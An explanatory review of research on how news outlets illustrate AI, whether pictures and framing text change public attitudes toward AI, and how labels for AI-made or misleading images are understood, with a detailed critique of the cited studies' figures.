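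In the Reuters Institute interview *What's wrong with the robots?*, Maggie Mustaklem, a design researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, criticizes editors for putting robots above articles about large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Mustaklem says nobody would put a photograph of a pear above an article about apples. Mustaklem also thinks pictures of glowing brains make AI seem cleverer than it is. That second objection has weakened as AI systems have become more capable, but a robot is still an odd way to illustrate a chatbot.

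Mustaklem thinks journalists' choice of pictures has causes besides carelessness. Most journalists use stock photographs, the people who choose the pictures rarely work with the people who write the articles, and a language model has no appearance to photograph. Alternatives such as the Better Images of AI pictures don't suit every subject, and none of them fitted when Mustaklem took on a healthcare client.

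### What search engines and image generators offer

An editor who searches for a picture of AI may find little except human-like images. Makhortykh and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI*, found that all of the top ten image results on Google and Yandex showed AI as human-like, usually as a schematic brain or a figure made of metal, plastic or pixels.

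Image generators can also depict AI as humanoids. For *Generative AI models generate AI hype*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan used Stable Diffusion, a generator released in 2022, to make 20 pictures from each of four prompts about AI. More than 90 percent of the pictures for each prompt contained humanoids. When they added "in healthcare" or "in science" to the prompt, only one picture in 20 had anything to do with either field. On the stock photo site Shutterstock, 11 of the first 20 results for "artificial intelligence" contained humanoids or robots.

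Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that the generator learned the pattern from stock photographs. They warn of a feedback loop in which newsrooms publish generated pictures of robots and developers then train new generators on them. AIhub's *Images of AI between fiction and function* (2025) makes a similar argument. Editors at the Slovak newspaper Dennik N often illustrate articles with the image generator Midjourney, according to DW's *The visual AI revolution that isn't yet*.

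The test covered one early generator, so it is weak evidence about current ones. The robots disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan replaced "artificial intelligence" with "machine learning" in the prompt. They recommend describing a concrete scene, such as a doctor looking at a scan on a computer.

### Counting pictures in German newspapers

*More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) examined the pictures published with articles about AI in six national newspapers and magazines in Germany, including *Der Spiegel* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The sample contained 589 articles with 818 pictures. Each article had "artificial intelligence" or "AI" (in German) in its headline or subtitle and appeared either in 2019 or in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

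Three trained coders recorded the main objects in each picture. A photograph of a scientist beside a robot would count as two objects, one human and one robot. The published figures are shares of all objects, so they are lower than the shares of pictures that contain each kind of object. They can be converted into shares of pictures because the study's instructions to coders, *Codebook on Visualizations of Artificial Intelligence in News Media Coverage* (2024), allowed each broad category only once per picture.

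| | 2019 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 150 | 668 |
| Objects | 219 | 1,009 |
| Humans, share of objects | 44% | 45% |
| Robots, share of objects | 16% | 7% |
| Pictures with a human (calculated) | about 64% | about 68% |
| Pictures with a robot (calculated) | about 23% | about 10% |

Most of the humans pictured were people in the story, such as scientists, managers and artists. Nearly all the later robots (97 percent) were coded as human-like, although that category also includes robotic arms and artificial limbs.

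Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the share of pictures with robots fell because ChatGPT gave journalists a different idea of what AI looks like. That is plausible, but a comparison of two years can't show the cause. The number of pictures with robots still nearly doubled, from about 35 to 67, because the newspapers published many more pictures about AI, so a regular reader may well have seen more robots than before.

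Counting robots also leaves out much of what the critics object to. Under the codebook, a brain counts as "human" and lines of code count as "computer", so a glowing blue brain would have added to the human share, and blue code could account for some of the growth in computers, from 9 to 13 percent of objects.

The coders also had a category for pictures meant to show AI itself, including robots, simulated brains and anything else that would make a viewer think of AI without reading the text. Such pictures appear to have made up 37 percent of the total in 2019 and 23 percent in 2022/23. If so, the clichés together accounted for at most about a quarter of the later pictures, not counting any that coders filed under people because a person stood beside the robot.

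### Does the picture match the article?

Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also looked for gaps between picture and text. They recorded which kind of AI each article covered, tabulated the objects pictured for each kind, and considered whether the combinations made sense. Coders did not judge whether each picture suited its article. The researchers ruled out a gap wherever the picture showed a person from the story.

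The paper concluded that there were no striking gaps and that most robot pictures appeared "in robotic topic contexts", but its own figures for 2022/23 contradict the claim about robot pictures. The numbers of robots in this table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Kind of AI in the article | Cases | Robots | Share with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, such as ChatGPT | 446 | 37 | 8% |
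| AI in general | 179 | 20 | 11% |
| Data processing | 56 | 4 | 7% |
| Mixed models | 42 | 4 | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| All others | 98 | 4 | 4% |

(The total of 72 robots is slightly higher than the 67 in the overall count, possibly because some articles covered several kinds of AI.)

Pictures of robots were most likely to appear with articles about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Engineers often train robots this way, so Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues considered the pictures suitable. But only three robot pictures appeared with such articles, and the codebook's category also included games. A low share of articles about generative AI had robot pictures, but generative AI was by far the most common subject, so about half of the robot pictures appeared with those articles. Articles about generative AI or AI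 in general accounted for 57 of the 72 robot pictures, or 79 percent.

The critics and the researchers are therefore both partly right. Few articles about ChatGPT had pictures of robots, but most of the robot pictures that did appear accompanied articles about generative AI or AI in general, which is the mismatch that Mustaklem describes.

### Opportunities and risks

A picture can match an article's subject but frame it in the opposite way, as when a menacing robot illustrates a hopeful article about robot nurses. The German study can't show how often this happened, because its coders judged the picture, caption, headline and subtitle together when answering six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the item presented opportunities or risks. They did not record separate frames for the image and the text.

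Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues used cluster analysis, a method that groups items with similar patterns of answers, and found five combined frames in 2019 and seven in 2022/23. The largest presented AI as an opportunity and accounted for 27 percent of pictures in 2019 and 22 percent in 2022/23. The share for a risk frame barely changed, from 22 to 21 percent. Other frames dealt with competition between countries or companies (17 and 15 percent) and with technical development (11 and 7 percent). A new frame that gave opportunities and risks equal weight accounted for 10 percent in 2022/23.

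Attention to risk increased even though the share of items with a risk frame stayed level. Coders found risks in 26 percent of items in 2019 and 39 percent in 2022/23 (p = .003), but many of the additional items fell into the new mixed frame. The share of items mentioning opportunities fell from 47 percent to just under 40. The paper reports a p of .91 for this decrease, but its test statistic implies .09, which is still not significant.

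The figures for opportunities are also the least reliable, because coders agreed on that question only 64 percent of the time. Two coders answering at random, each saying "yes" to 40 percent of items, would have agreed 52 percent of the time. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues kept the question because agreement averaged 86 percent across all six questions, but that average doesn't make the answers to this one more accurate.

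### Sorting online pictures by machine

Researchers who study online news have far more pictures than people can code by hand. Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, took theirs from AITopics, a website that collects AI news and posts from many other sites. An image-recognition program described each picture as a list of numbers, and a second program sorted pictures with similar numbers into ten groups. The researchers then looked at the groups and interpreted them as three frames:

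- **Psychological distance:** lifelike pictures of AI as a physical thing, which may make it feel closer to readers.
- **Dialectical relationships:** pictures that set humans and machines side by side, for example as friends or rivals.
- **Sensationalism:** pictures whose colours and symbols may provoke an emotional reaction.

These frames cover only images, so they aren't comparable with the German frames, which combine pictures and text. Their names also describe reactions that readers might have, but the sorting did not test whether readers have them.

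Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues report that Zhai and colleagues found robots were the most common type of picture and became more common between 2015 and 2019. This finding and the German result may both be correct, although they seem to conflict. A program that groups pictures by appearance may put a close-up of a celebrity in one group and a speaker on a stage in another, so robots could be the largest single group even if people appeared more often overall.

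*The gendered lens of AI* (Chen, Zhai and Sun, 2024) used the same website and a similar method, and its figures give a rough estimate of how common human-like machines were. The study covered 95,833 pictures published from 2010 to 2022 by news sites, technology sites, social media and other platforms. Software found exactly one face in 28,199 of them and classed 21,595 of these faces as human. The other 6,600 or so were human-like, such as robots and cartoon characters. They made up 23 percent of the single faces but only about 7 percent of all the pictures. The estimate leaves out brains, faceless robots and pictures with several faces, and the classification was only 91 percent accurate in a test.

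Of the human faces, 83.5 percent were men's. The proportion did not differ significantly between news sites, social media and the other platforms.

### Why the counts differ

These counts probably depend on the year. The rise in robots that Zhai and colleagues reported ended in 2019, when about 23 percent of the German pictures still contained one. None of the counts goes beyond October 2023, so they can't show what readers see now that image generators are better and more newsrooms have tried them.

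The type of publication may matter more than the country. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yeqing Kong that found people in 72 percent of AI pictures in *The New York Times* and 85 percent in *China Daily*, so German newspapers aren't unusual in mostly showing people. Large newspapers can send a photographer to a scientist's laboratory, while a small technology site that wants a picture for every post may rely on stock libraries. None of these studies tested that explanation. The German sample left out tabloids, where the researchers had found few illustrated articles about AI.

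The choice of picture also depends on the article's subject. An article about AI endangering humanity has no obvious photograph to go with it, as an interview with a company founder does. *Robots and Code* (Krause, 2024) describes a tendency in German quality media to illustrate the dangers of AI with robots, androids and code from science fiction. It covers only selected articles on that topic, published from January to September 2024, so it can't show how common these pictures are in AI news generally.

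Counting pictures does not measure their effect on readers. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a survey in which 25 percent of the British public defined AI as robots, and think this is "no doubt in part" because of the media. But people also see robots in films, and editors may choose pictures of robots because readers already associate them with AI. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues likewise presume that well-matched pictures contribute to a more accurate public debate, but their study did not test this, and doing so would take an experiment.

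## How do pictures and text together change attitudes toward AI?

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested whether pictures and words change people's opinions of AI. They ran their experiment in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. A sentence about AI's promise or its dangers slightly changed people's support for AI. Pictures made no clear difference on average, but their effect seemed to depend on the words beside them. Later experiments also provide evidence that words can change opinions of AI, but much less evidence about pictures.

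### Siri, Ultron and the end of humanity

The survey organisation NORC recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a short definition of AI as the ability of computers to make decisions and think in ways similar to humans. One group read nothing more. A second read that AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". A third read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity", and a fourth read both sentences in random order. Researchers call the hopeful version a "social progress" frame and the alarming one a "Pandora's box" frame. In a 2018 master's thesis, Obozintsev found that these were the two most common frames in a small sample of American news about AI.

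Bingaman and colleagues crossed the four texts with four picture conditions, making 16 groups of about 120 people:

- no picture
- an Amazon Echo Dot speaker and the logo of Apple's assistant Siri
- two real personal robots, which looked somewhat human but not enough to be eerie
- menacing AIs from films, namely a Terminator robot with the logo of Skynet, the system that controls it, and Ultron from the *Avengers* series.

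People then rated their support for developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the ratings for a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the alarming one. This was the only significant difference between the texts (p < .05, d = .17). People who read neither sentence averaged 2.50, and neither sentence changed support significantly from that baseline. People who read both averaged 2.55.

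The choice of pictures had no significant main effect on support (p = .25). The paper's variance figures imply that average support differed by at most about 0.12 points, or 0.13 standard deviations, between any two picture groups. Caprini's experiment on partisan news pictures found an average effect of 0.11, so Bingaman and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size.

The interaction between text and picture was significant but small (p = .01, partial eta squared = .01). Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the Echo and Siri with the hopeful sentence, and lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film AIs with the alarming one. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people did not know AI well enough to interpret the pictures without a sentence of similar meaning to guide them.

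### Why half a point is too much

The difference between 2.70 and 2.22 exaggerates the combined effect of pictures and text because these are the highest and lowest of 16 group averages. The top group probably scored high partly because it happened to include more people who already liked AI, and the bottom group probably scored low partly because it happened to include fewer. Even if the texts and pictures had no effect, the highest and lowest averages of 16 groups this size would typically differ by about 0.3 points.

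A repeat of the experiment would probably find a gap smaller than 0.48 points. The 16 averages varied about 2.5 times as much as they would by chance alone, so about 40 percent of that variation was probably noise. As a rough correction, shrinking the gap by 40 percent leaves about 0.29 points, or a d of roughly 0.3. This correction may be slightly too large, because the researchers' hypotheses already implied that the two extreme groups would fall near the top and bottom.

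Only part of the 0.48-point gap between the two groups is an interaction between text and picture. The groups differed in both, so the gap also includes the effect of the text on its own, 0.18 points, and any effect of the picture on its own, at most 0.12. Together these could account for up to 0.30 points.

The interaction test also covers all 16 groups at once, so it shows that the effect of the pictures probably depended on the text in some way, but not that matching pairs were responsible. A direct test would compare how much film AIs lower support, relative to the Echo and Siri, beside the alarming sentence and beside the hopeful one. If matching matters, the drop should be larger beside the alarming sentence. Bingaman and colleagues do not report this comparison. With about 120 people per group, the pictures' effects beside the two sentences would have had to differ by about a third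 of a point for the difference to be significant.

The study tested whether the results varied with gender, education, age, party and religious attendance. Five of the 15 possible interactions were significant, when chance would produce about one, and three of the five involved gender. The paper doesn't report the direction of these interactions, so it is unclear whether men or women responded more to the film AIs.

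Some of the paper's other figures and claims need correcting:

- It gives the overall average as 2.65, which is impossible because the averages for the four texts run from 2.41 to 2.59. The variance table implies an overall average of about 2.50. The printed standard deviation of 0.74 is also too low, and the table implies 0.91.
- It cites the 2015 experiment by Powell and colleagues as having found that picture and text interacted in shaping opinion, with congruent pairs the most powerful. Powell and colleagues predicted this but found no interaction.

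The second error matters more because it makes the 2020 finding look like a confirmation of earlier work. The interaction was new, and the climate experiments had produced mixed results on the same question.

The experiment by Bingaman and colleagues can't test whether text shapes opinion while pictures shape the intention to act, although its main effects seem to fit that idea. They asked participants only for their opinions, not whether they would use an AI product, sign a petition or donate to a campaign.

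The pictures were also unusual for the news. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found that German newspapers illustrated AI mostly with people, but none of the pictures in this study showed people. Each kind of AI had only one set of pictures. The Echo and Siri are well-known products, so people who like Amazon or Apple may have responded to the brand.

### Later experiments with pictures of AI

In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) used real Twitter posts that each combined words with AI-made pictures. In December 2022, 1,035 Americans each saw either one of four posts about image generators or none. One was from the founder of an AI company, who shared two pictures and argued that "making AI art is real art". Another was from an artist, who shared four pictures and said he was "extremely concerned" that they looked entirely human-made. The other two were a CNN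 headline about artists' fury at AI companies for using their work and a *New York Times* report on both sides of a dispute over an art prize.

Compared with no post, the founder's post raised support for AI art by 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and the artist's post lowered it by 0.28. The CNN post lowered it by 0.16, which was not quite significant (p = .07), and the two-sided post made no clear difference. None of the posts significantly changed belief that image generators would take artists' jobs or steal their styles, compared with no post.

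The founder's and the artist's posts produced a gap of about half a point. That is as large as the gap between Bingaman's extreme groups, but these two groups weren't picked out of 16 for being the most extreme. Brewer and colleagues say they can't tell whether the text, the pictures or the source caused the gap. The text probably caused much of it, since both men showed impressive AI-made pictures but drew opposite conclusions from them. But the pictures also differed, and readers may trust an artist and a company founder to different degrees.

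Unlike the pictures in Bingaman's experiment, such as the Terminator, the pictures in this one were also evidence of what AI can do. A convincing AI-made painting shows that AI can paint convincingly, which could increase either admiration or alarm, depending on the words beside the picture.

Other experiments have varied how a particular AI system looks. In *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, Baake, Schmitt and Metag showed 491 people AI-made avatars presenting science, and people trusted the more realistic avatars more. This goes against the "uncanny valley", the idea that an almost human figure makes people uneasy. Bingaman and colleagues had tried to avoid that effect when choosing robots. *How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes* (2025) suggests that stories combined with pictures can improve attitudes toward such robots.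 But people may trust a presenter or like a robot without supporting AI research or opposing a ban.

Experiments on how pictures and text affect attitudes toward AI often change several things at once. In *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024), the robot-like version of an AI adviser had a picture of a humanoid robot, the name ZAX-D2 and the pronoun "it". If people trust such an adviser less than a human-like one called Maya, the cause could be the picture, the name or the pronoun.

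### Showing people an image generator's bias

Pictures can also inform people about AI's faults. Image generators reproduce stereotypes, but people have to see many of their pictures to notice the pattern. In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) made such patterns visible by blending large numbers of pictures into one. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion XL for portraits of 40 kinds of people, such as "a doctor" or "a felon". For each kind, they lined up the faces and took the median colour at every point to produce a single blurred portrait.

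They then randomly assigned 291 Americans to see either the 40 portraits, each captioned with its prompt, or a table listing the percentage of men and women and the average skin tone in the pictures for each prompt. The experiment didn't include a group that saw both, as readers of a news article might, or a control group that saw neither.

People rated their agreement with five statements about AI before and after, on a scale from 1 to 5.

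| Attitude | Change after portraits | Change after table | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts what AI produces | −0.42 | −0.60 | .064 |
| Thinks AI treats groups equally | −0.64 | −0.85 | .152 |
| Thinks AI is good for society | −0.09 | −0.27 | .056 |
| Thinks developers act responsibly | −0.08 | −0.15 | .546 |
| Feels informed about AI | +0.13 | −0.08 | .068 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that the portraits communicate bias as effectively as the table, in about a third less time (56 seconds against 83). The time saving is clear, but it is not clear that the portraits are equally effective, because that claim rests on finding no significant differences at a demanding threshold of p < .01. The table lowered all four attitudes toward AI and its developers more than the portraits did. For trust, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.37 points, and the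 upper figure is more than half of the table's effect.

Some of the change may come from repeating the questions or rewording them, rather than from the portraits or the table. Without a group that saw neither, it is impossible to know how far answers would have shifted just because people answered twice. People first judged whether AI systems "treat" all groups equally, and afterwards whether AI technologies "represent" them equally. Someone who has just seen that nearly every "banker" is a man has an obvious reason to disagree with the second statement, whatever they think about the first.

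People who saw the table were somewhat more willing to share what they had learned than people who saw the blurred portraits (3.55 against 3.20, p = .018), and the two groups were about equally willing to support rules requiring companies to audit their systems. These results don't support the idea that pictures are especially good at making people want to act. But blurred portraits are unlikely to stir feelings the way a photograph of victims does.

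Republicans who saw the portraits rated the bias a more serious concern than those who saw the table did (3.90 against 3.02), while Democrats and independents showed no such difference. Ding and colleagues think portraits may therefore reach people who otherwise respond less to information about AI bias. But this finding was one of only two significant results among 114 tests of this kind, and chance alone would produce about one.

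The portraits also have a built-in weakness, because a single face can't show a proportion such as "mostly" or "slightly less than half" the way a percentage can. According to the table, only 42 percent of the generator's "volunteers" were men, yet software classified the blended portrait as a man. The researchers used different programs for the two classifications, which may explain part of the mismatch. Ding and colleagues also warn that the portraits could reinforce the stereotypes they are meant to expose if people share them without an explanation. For example, the blended "felon" has dark skin, and only the accompanying text can make clear that this is the generator's bias and not a fact about felons.

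### How much can words do alone?

Experiments that vary only the text help show how large these effects are by comparison. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2026) reversed Caprini's experiment by keeping the picture fixed and changing the text. They showed 1,151 people in Germany a short newspaper article about robots that work alongside factory staff. The article was either positive or negative and dealt with safety, jobs or workers' autonomy.

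People who read a positive article rated the robots' overall value at 60.0 out of 100, compared with 56.8 for the negative articles, a d of about 0.16. The effect on perceived safety was about twice as large. (The paper says that negative articles raised perceived risk but prints a lower figure for them, 55.8 against 61.4, so the figures probably measure safety.)

In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 people in Germany an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. The article stressed either progress or risk, and it described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither.

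The researchers report that the progress version raised trust in AI by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale (p = .001), but this figure applies only to articles that described the chatbot as neither warm nor precise. The published coefficients imply an effect of about 0.03 points for articles that called it warm and −0.05 for those that called it precise. The average effect across all three kinds of article is about 0.14 points (d ≈ 0.10), which is probably not quite statistically significant.

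Longer texts can change attitudes more. In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans each read a mock news article of just over 400 words about AI's benefits, a similar article about its risks, or only a definition of AI. Compared with the definition, the article about benefits raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, and the article about risks lowered it by 0.67.

The two articles are easier to compare with each other than with the definition, because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but set no minimum time for people who saw only the definition. The people left in the article groups may therefore have differed from those in the definition group. The gap between the two articles was 0.91 points, about half a standard deviation. Both articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education, so readers probably learned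 several new arguments as well as seeing a different emphasis.

Describing AI as if it were a person seems to affect readers' attitudes much less than the argument does. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), four groups read seven or eight pages about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of these texts used human-like language, for example saying that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other half referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited articles about AI catastrophes. The study had 815 participants after the researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test.

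They measured views on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety tests work and whether AI is good for society. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like language for every outcome except one, where it was inconclusive. *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), which tested human-like descriptions on 954 people, also found no overall effect on trust, according to Hou and colleagues.

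After reading the articles about catastrophes, people became much less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive. These are only before-and-after changes among 97 people. The questions on safety testing were also different the second time, and everyone got them in the same order, so the questions may account for some of the drop in confidence.

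The table compares the effects of the different texts. The differences are partly rough calculations from published figures.

| What differed | People | Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence on AI's promise or dangers | 1,936 | Support for AI | 0.17 |
| Short article for or against factory robots | 1,151 | Value of the robots | 0.16 |
| Article on a medical chatbot, progress or risk | 862 | Trust in AI | 0.10 |
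| Article of about 400 words on benefits or risks | about 3,000 | Support for developing AI | 0.5 |
| Human-like or plain language | 718 | Views on harm, control, jobs, safety and society | Little or none |

The result for human-like language is indirect evidence about the complaint that pictures of robots and glowing brains make AI seem too human. If pages of human-like language barely change what people think, one picture of a robot may not change much either. But the analogy is imperfect, because a robot is much easier to notice than a choice of verb. Hou and colleagues also point out that small effects could still build up over years of exposure.

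### Do the 2020 results still hold?

In March 2020 many Americans knew AI mainly from films and voice assistants. Many people have since used chatbots that write, program and explain things, which could have weakened or strengthened the effects of pictures and text. People with experience of AI may have firmer opinions that a sentence or picture can't easily shift. But Bingaman and colleagues suggested that pictures alone had no effect because people were too unfamiliar with AI to interpret them. If that is right, pictures should have more effect now.

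Text still seems to change attitudes toward AI. The effects in the experiments on factory robots and the medical chatbot were about the same size as in 2020, and the effect of the 400-word articles was larger. These experiments differ in country, topic and question, so they can't show whether the effect of framing has become slightly stronger or weaker.

Silva Luna and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on familiarity. In August 2025 they measured people's "AI competence", an average of how much they used AI, knew about it and liked it. People with higher scores trusted AI much more, as expected when the score includes liking AI. But the estimated change in the progress and risk articles' effect on trust was almost exactly zero for each extra point of competence. The true change could plausibly be up to 0.15 points in either direction, so two people who are two points apart in competence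 might still respond quite differently.

Brewer and colleagues also found that the posts about image generators had similar effects on people whether or not they followed technology news closely. But the worried artist's post lowered support more among people who watched a lot of science fiction. Knowledge of the subject an AI system deals with may matter too. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), an experiment with 1,256 people, human-like design made an AI financial adviser seem less risky by increasing trust, and this indirect effect depended on how much people knew about finance.

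Familiarity with AI may still make a difference. Someone who rarely uses AI in 2025 has heard far more about it than most people had in 2020, so comparing light and heavy users today can't fully replace comparing the two years.

The interaction between picture and text is less certain to appear again. A second experiment by Silva Luna and colleagues came closest to testing it. In that experiment, 868 people read a hopeful or worrying article about AI and then talked to a chatbot, either "Kai", which had a human avatar and a warm tone, or "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and a concise style. People felt a stronger personal connection with Kai, by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, but didn't trust it more. The chatbot's design had about the same effect after either article, so there was no sign of an interaction. However, a chatbot's avatar differs from a news picture, and neither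 chatbot was menacing.

The pictures may also have changed in meaning. A smart speaker was a reasonable symbol of everyday AI in 2020 but may look dated beside a modern chatbot. Warnings that AI could end humanity may once have brought *The Terminator* to mind, while the articles that Hou and colleagues used in 2026 compared AI to nuclear weapons. Using AI has not given people a shared idea of what it is. Participants in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) described modern systems as "assistants", "proto-entities" or an "invisible friend". The paper argues that people still think of AI as human-like but have not settled on how, which leaves more room for new frames to change their minds.

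Repeating the 2020 experiment with current pictures would show whether the interaction was real. Researchers could drop most of the 16 groups and pair the hopeful and alarming sentences with several pictures of menacing robots and several of ordinary people using chatbots. They would need about 780 people per group to detect an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations reliably, more than six times as many as in 2020.

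## How should a label for AI-made or misleading pictures be worded?

The evidence so far favours labels that name the specific problem. A label on an old photograph with a false date would give the real date, and a label on an AI-made illustration of a true story would make clear that AI made the picture but that the story is true. Readers may draw conclusions from a label that its author never intended. In one large experiment, they treated the label "AI-generated" partly as a judgement on the story, although the label doesn't indicate whether the story is true.

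### Process labels, harm labels and context notes

*Labeling AI-Generated Content* distinguishes two goals a label can have. One is to inform viewers about how the content was made or edited. The other is to reduce the chance that the content misleads them, whether or not AI made it. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, call labels with the first goal process-based and those with the second harm-based. A context note goes further than either by explaining what the picture really shows.

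Suppose one post has a genuine 2015 photograph of a flooded high street with the caption "Our high street this morning", although the street is dry today. Another has a realistic AI-made picture of a flooded school above a true report that a flood closed the school yesterday.

| Label | Old photograph with a false date | AI-made picture with a true report |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | Wrong | Right about the picture, but readers may doubt the report |
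| "Captured with a camera" | Right, but may seem to confirm the caption | Wrong |
| "Manipulated" | Wrong, because nobody altered the photograph | Suggests that somebody meant to deceive |
| "Misleading" | Right, but doesn't identify the problem | Wrong about the report, though some readers may take the picture for a photograph |
| "Photograph from 2015" | Right, and corrects the date | Wrong |
| "AI illustration of yesterday's flood" | Wrong | Right about both the picture and the report |

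YouTube adds the disclosure "Captured with a camera" to a video's description when data in the file confirm that the content is authentic (Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues, 2025, *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*). A platform that labelled only AI-made pictures would label a true report illustrated with an AI-made picture, but not a real photo with a false caption.

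### What people take the words to mean

In 2023 Ziv Epstein, David Rand and colleagues studied how people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China understood possible labels. According to MIT Media Lab's *How should AI-generated content be labeled*, people associated "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" most closely with content made using AI. They associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" most closely with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. So "manipulated" is a poor label for an AI illustration that isn't misleading.

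Translation can also change a label's meaning. MIT Sloan reports that Chinese speakers associated the word "artificial" with human involvement, whereas in English, Portuguese and Spanish it suggests automation.

Softer wording can make content seem more credible. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure on Perception of News* describes a study in which people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". But softer words aren't better if they're inaccurate, and "AI-assisted" would understate what the AI did if an editor typed a prompt and published the resulting picture.

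In 2024, Meta began labelling pictures "Made with AI". People who had used an AI tool for small edits, such as extending a background, complained that the label was unfair, according to *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels, But Ensuring Media Accuracy Is No Easy Task* in Tech Policy Press. Meta changed the wording to "AI Info", which offends fewer people but, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out, may not tell readers much about how AI was used.

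### Do harm labels work better than process labels?

Wittenberg and colleagues tested nine labels on 7,579 Americans in two preregistered experiments in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-made picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. The first experiment used 14 such posts and the second used 29. People said how likely they were to share the post or engage with it in other ways, did an unrelated task, and then rated their belief in the post's main claims.

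The table shows how much each label changed belief compared with no label, in standard deviations. The figures marked "about" are calculated from other published results.

| Experiment | Label | What it told people | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI-Generated | AI generated the media | −0.14 |
| 1 | Artificial | Somebody edited or digitally altered the content | about −0.20 |
| 1 | False | Independent fact-checkers had reviewed the media | −0.23 |
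| 1 | Manipulated | Somebody altered, manipulated or fabricated the media | −0.27 |
| 2 | Altered | Somebody edited or digitally altered the image | about −0.17 |
| 2 | Misleading | The image could mislead people | about −0.21 |
| 2 | AI-Generated | AI generated the image | about −0.23 |
| 2 | Misleading and altered | Both | −0.28 |
| 2 | Misleading and AI-generated | Both | −0.34 |

Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" reduced it significantly less than "Manipulated" did, but not significantly less than "False" did. In the second, "AI-Generated" seems to have worked about as well as "Misleading". People rated "AI-Generated" 0.21 standard deviations more helpful than "Misleading" for judging whether the content was true, although the "AI-Generated" label contained no information about that.

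The labels differed more in their effect on engagement. "AI-Generated" had no significant effect on people's willingness to share, like or comment on the post in either experiment, and Wittenberg and colleagues conclude that process labels can reduce belief without necessarily changing engagement. The first experiment supports this conclusion more strongly than the second. In the first, "AI-Generated" reduced willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations, while the other three labels reduced it by an average of about 0.19. In the second, the reductions were 0.07 and about 0.12. When both experiments are pooled, the true effect of "AI-Generated" on sharing could plausibly be anywhere from a reduction of 0.14 to an increase of 0.02.

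A German experiment also found little difference between the two kinds of label. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts in April 2025, half of them with AI-made or AI-altered pictures, and asked whether the event in each picture had happened. "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations and "Misleading" by 0.28. But the "Misleading" label also included small print disclosing that the post contained AI-made media, so the experiment compared a process label with one that combined both kinds. The question also suited the process label, because learning that AI made a picture is a good reason to doubt that it shows a real event.

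Process labels, which describe how a picture was made, don't always reduce belief. *It Works When It Works* reports two experiments on political pictures in which AI labels made people think humans had played a smaller part in making the picture, even when it was not AI-generated. The labels did not affect how true people thought the content was or whether they intended to engage with it.

### When the story is true

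Every post in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues was misleading, so any drop in belief was an improvement. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* warns that labels may lead people to confuse whether a picture is authentic with whether the information beside it is true, and so to doubt true information.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues paired true and false claims with AI-made and human-made pictures, in all four combinations. Most of the human-made pictures were photographs. In April 2025, 1,354 participants in the United States and the European Union each judged 24 posts. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw the label "AI-generated" on every AI-made picture. A third group saw the same label, but one in three posts was wrongly labelled or wrongly left unlabelled. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the control group. The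 figures marked "about" are rough calculations from the published model.

| Post | Change in the share of people who believed the claim |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-made picture | −2.8 percentage points |
| True claim, AI-made picture | about −5 points |
| False claim, human-made picture | about +3 points |
| True claim, human-made picture | No clear change |

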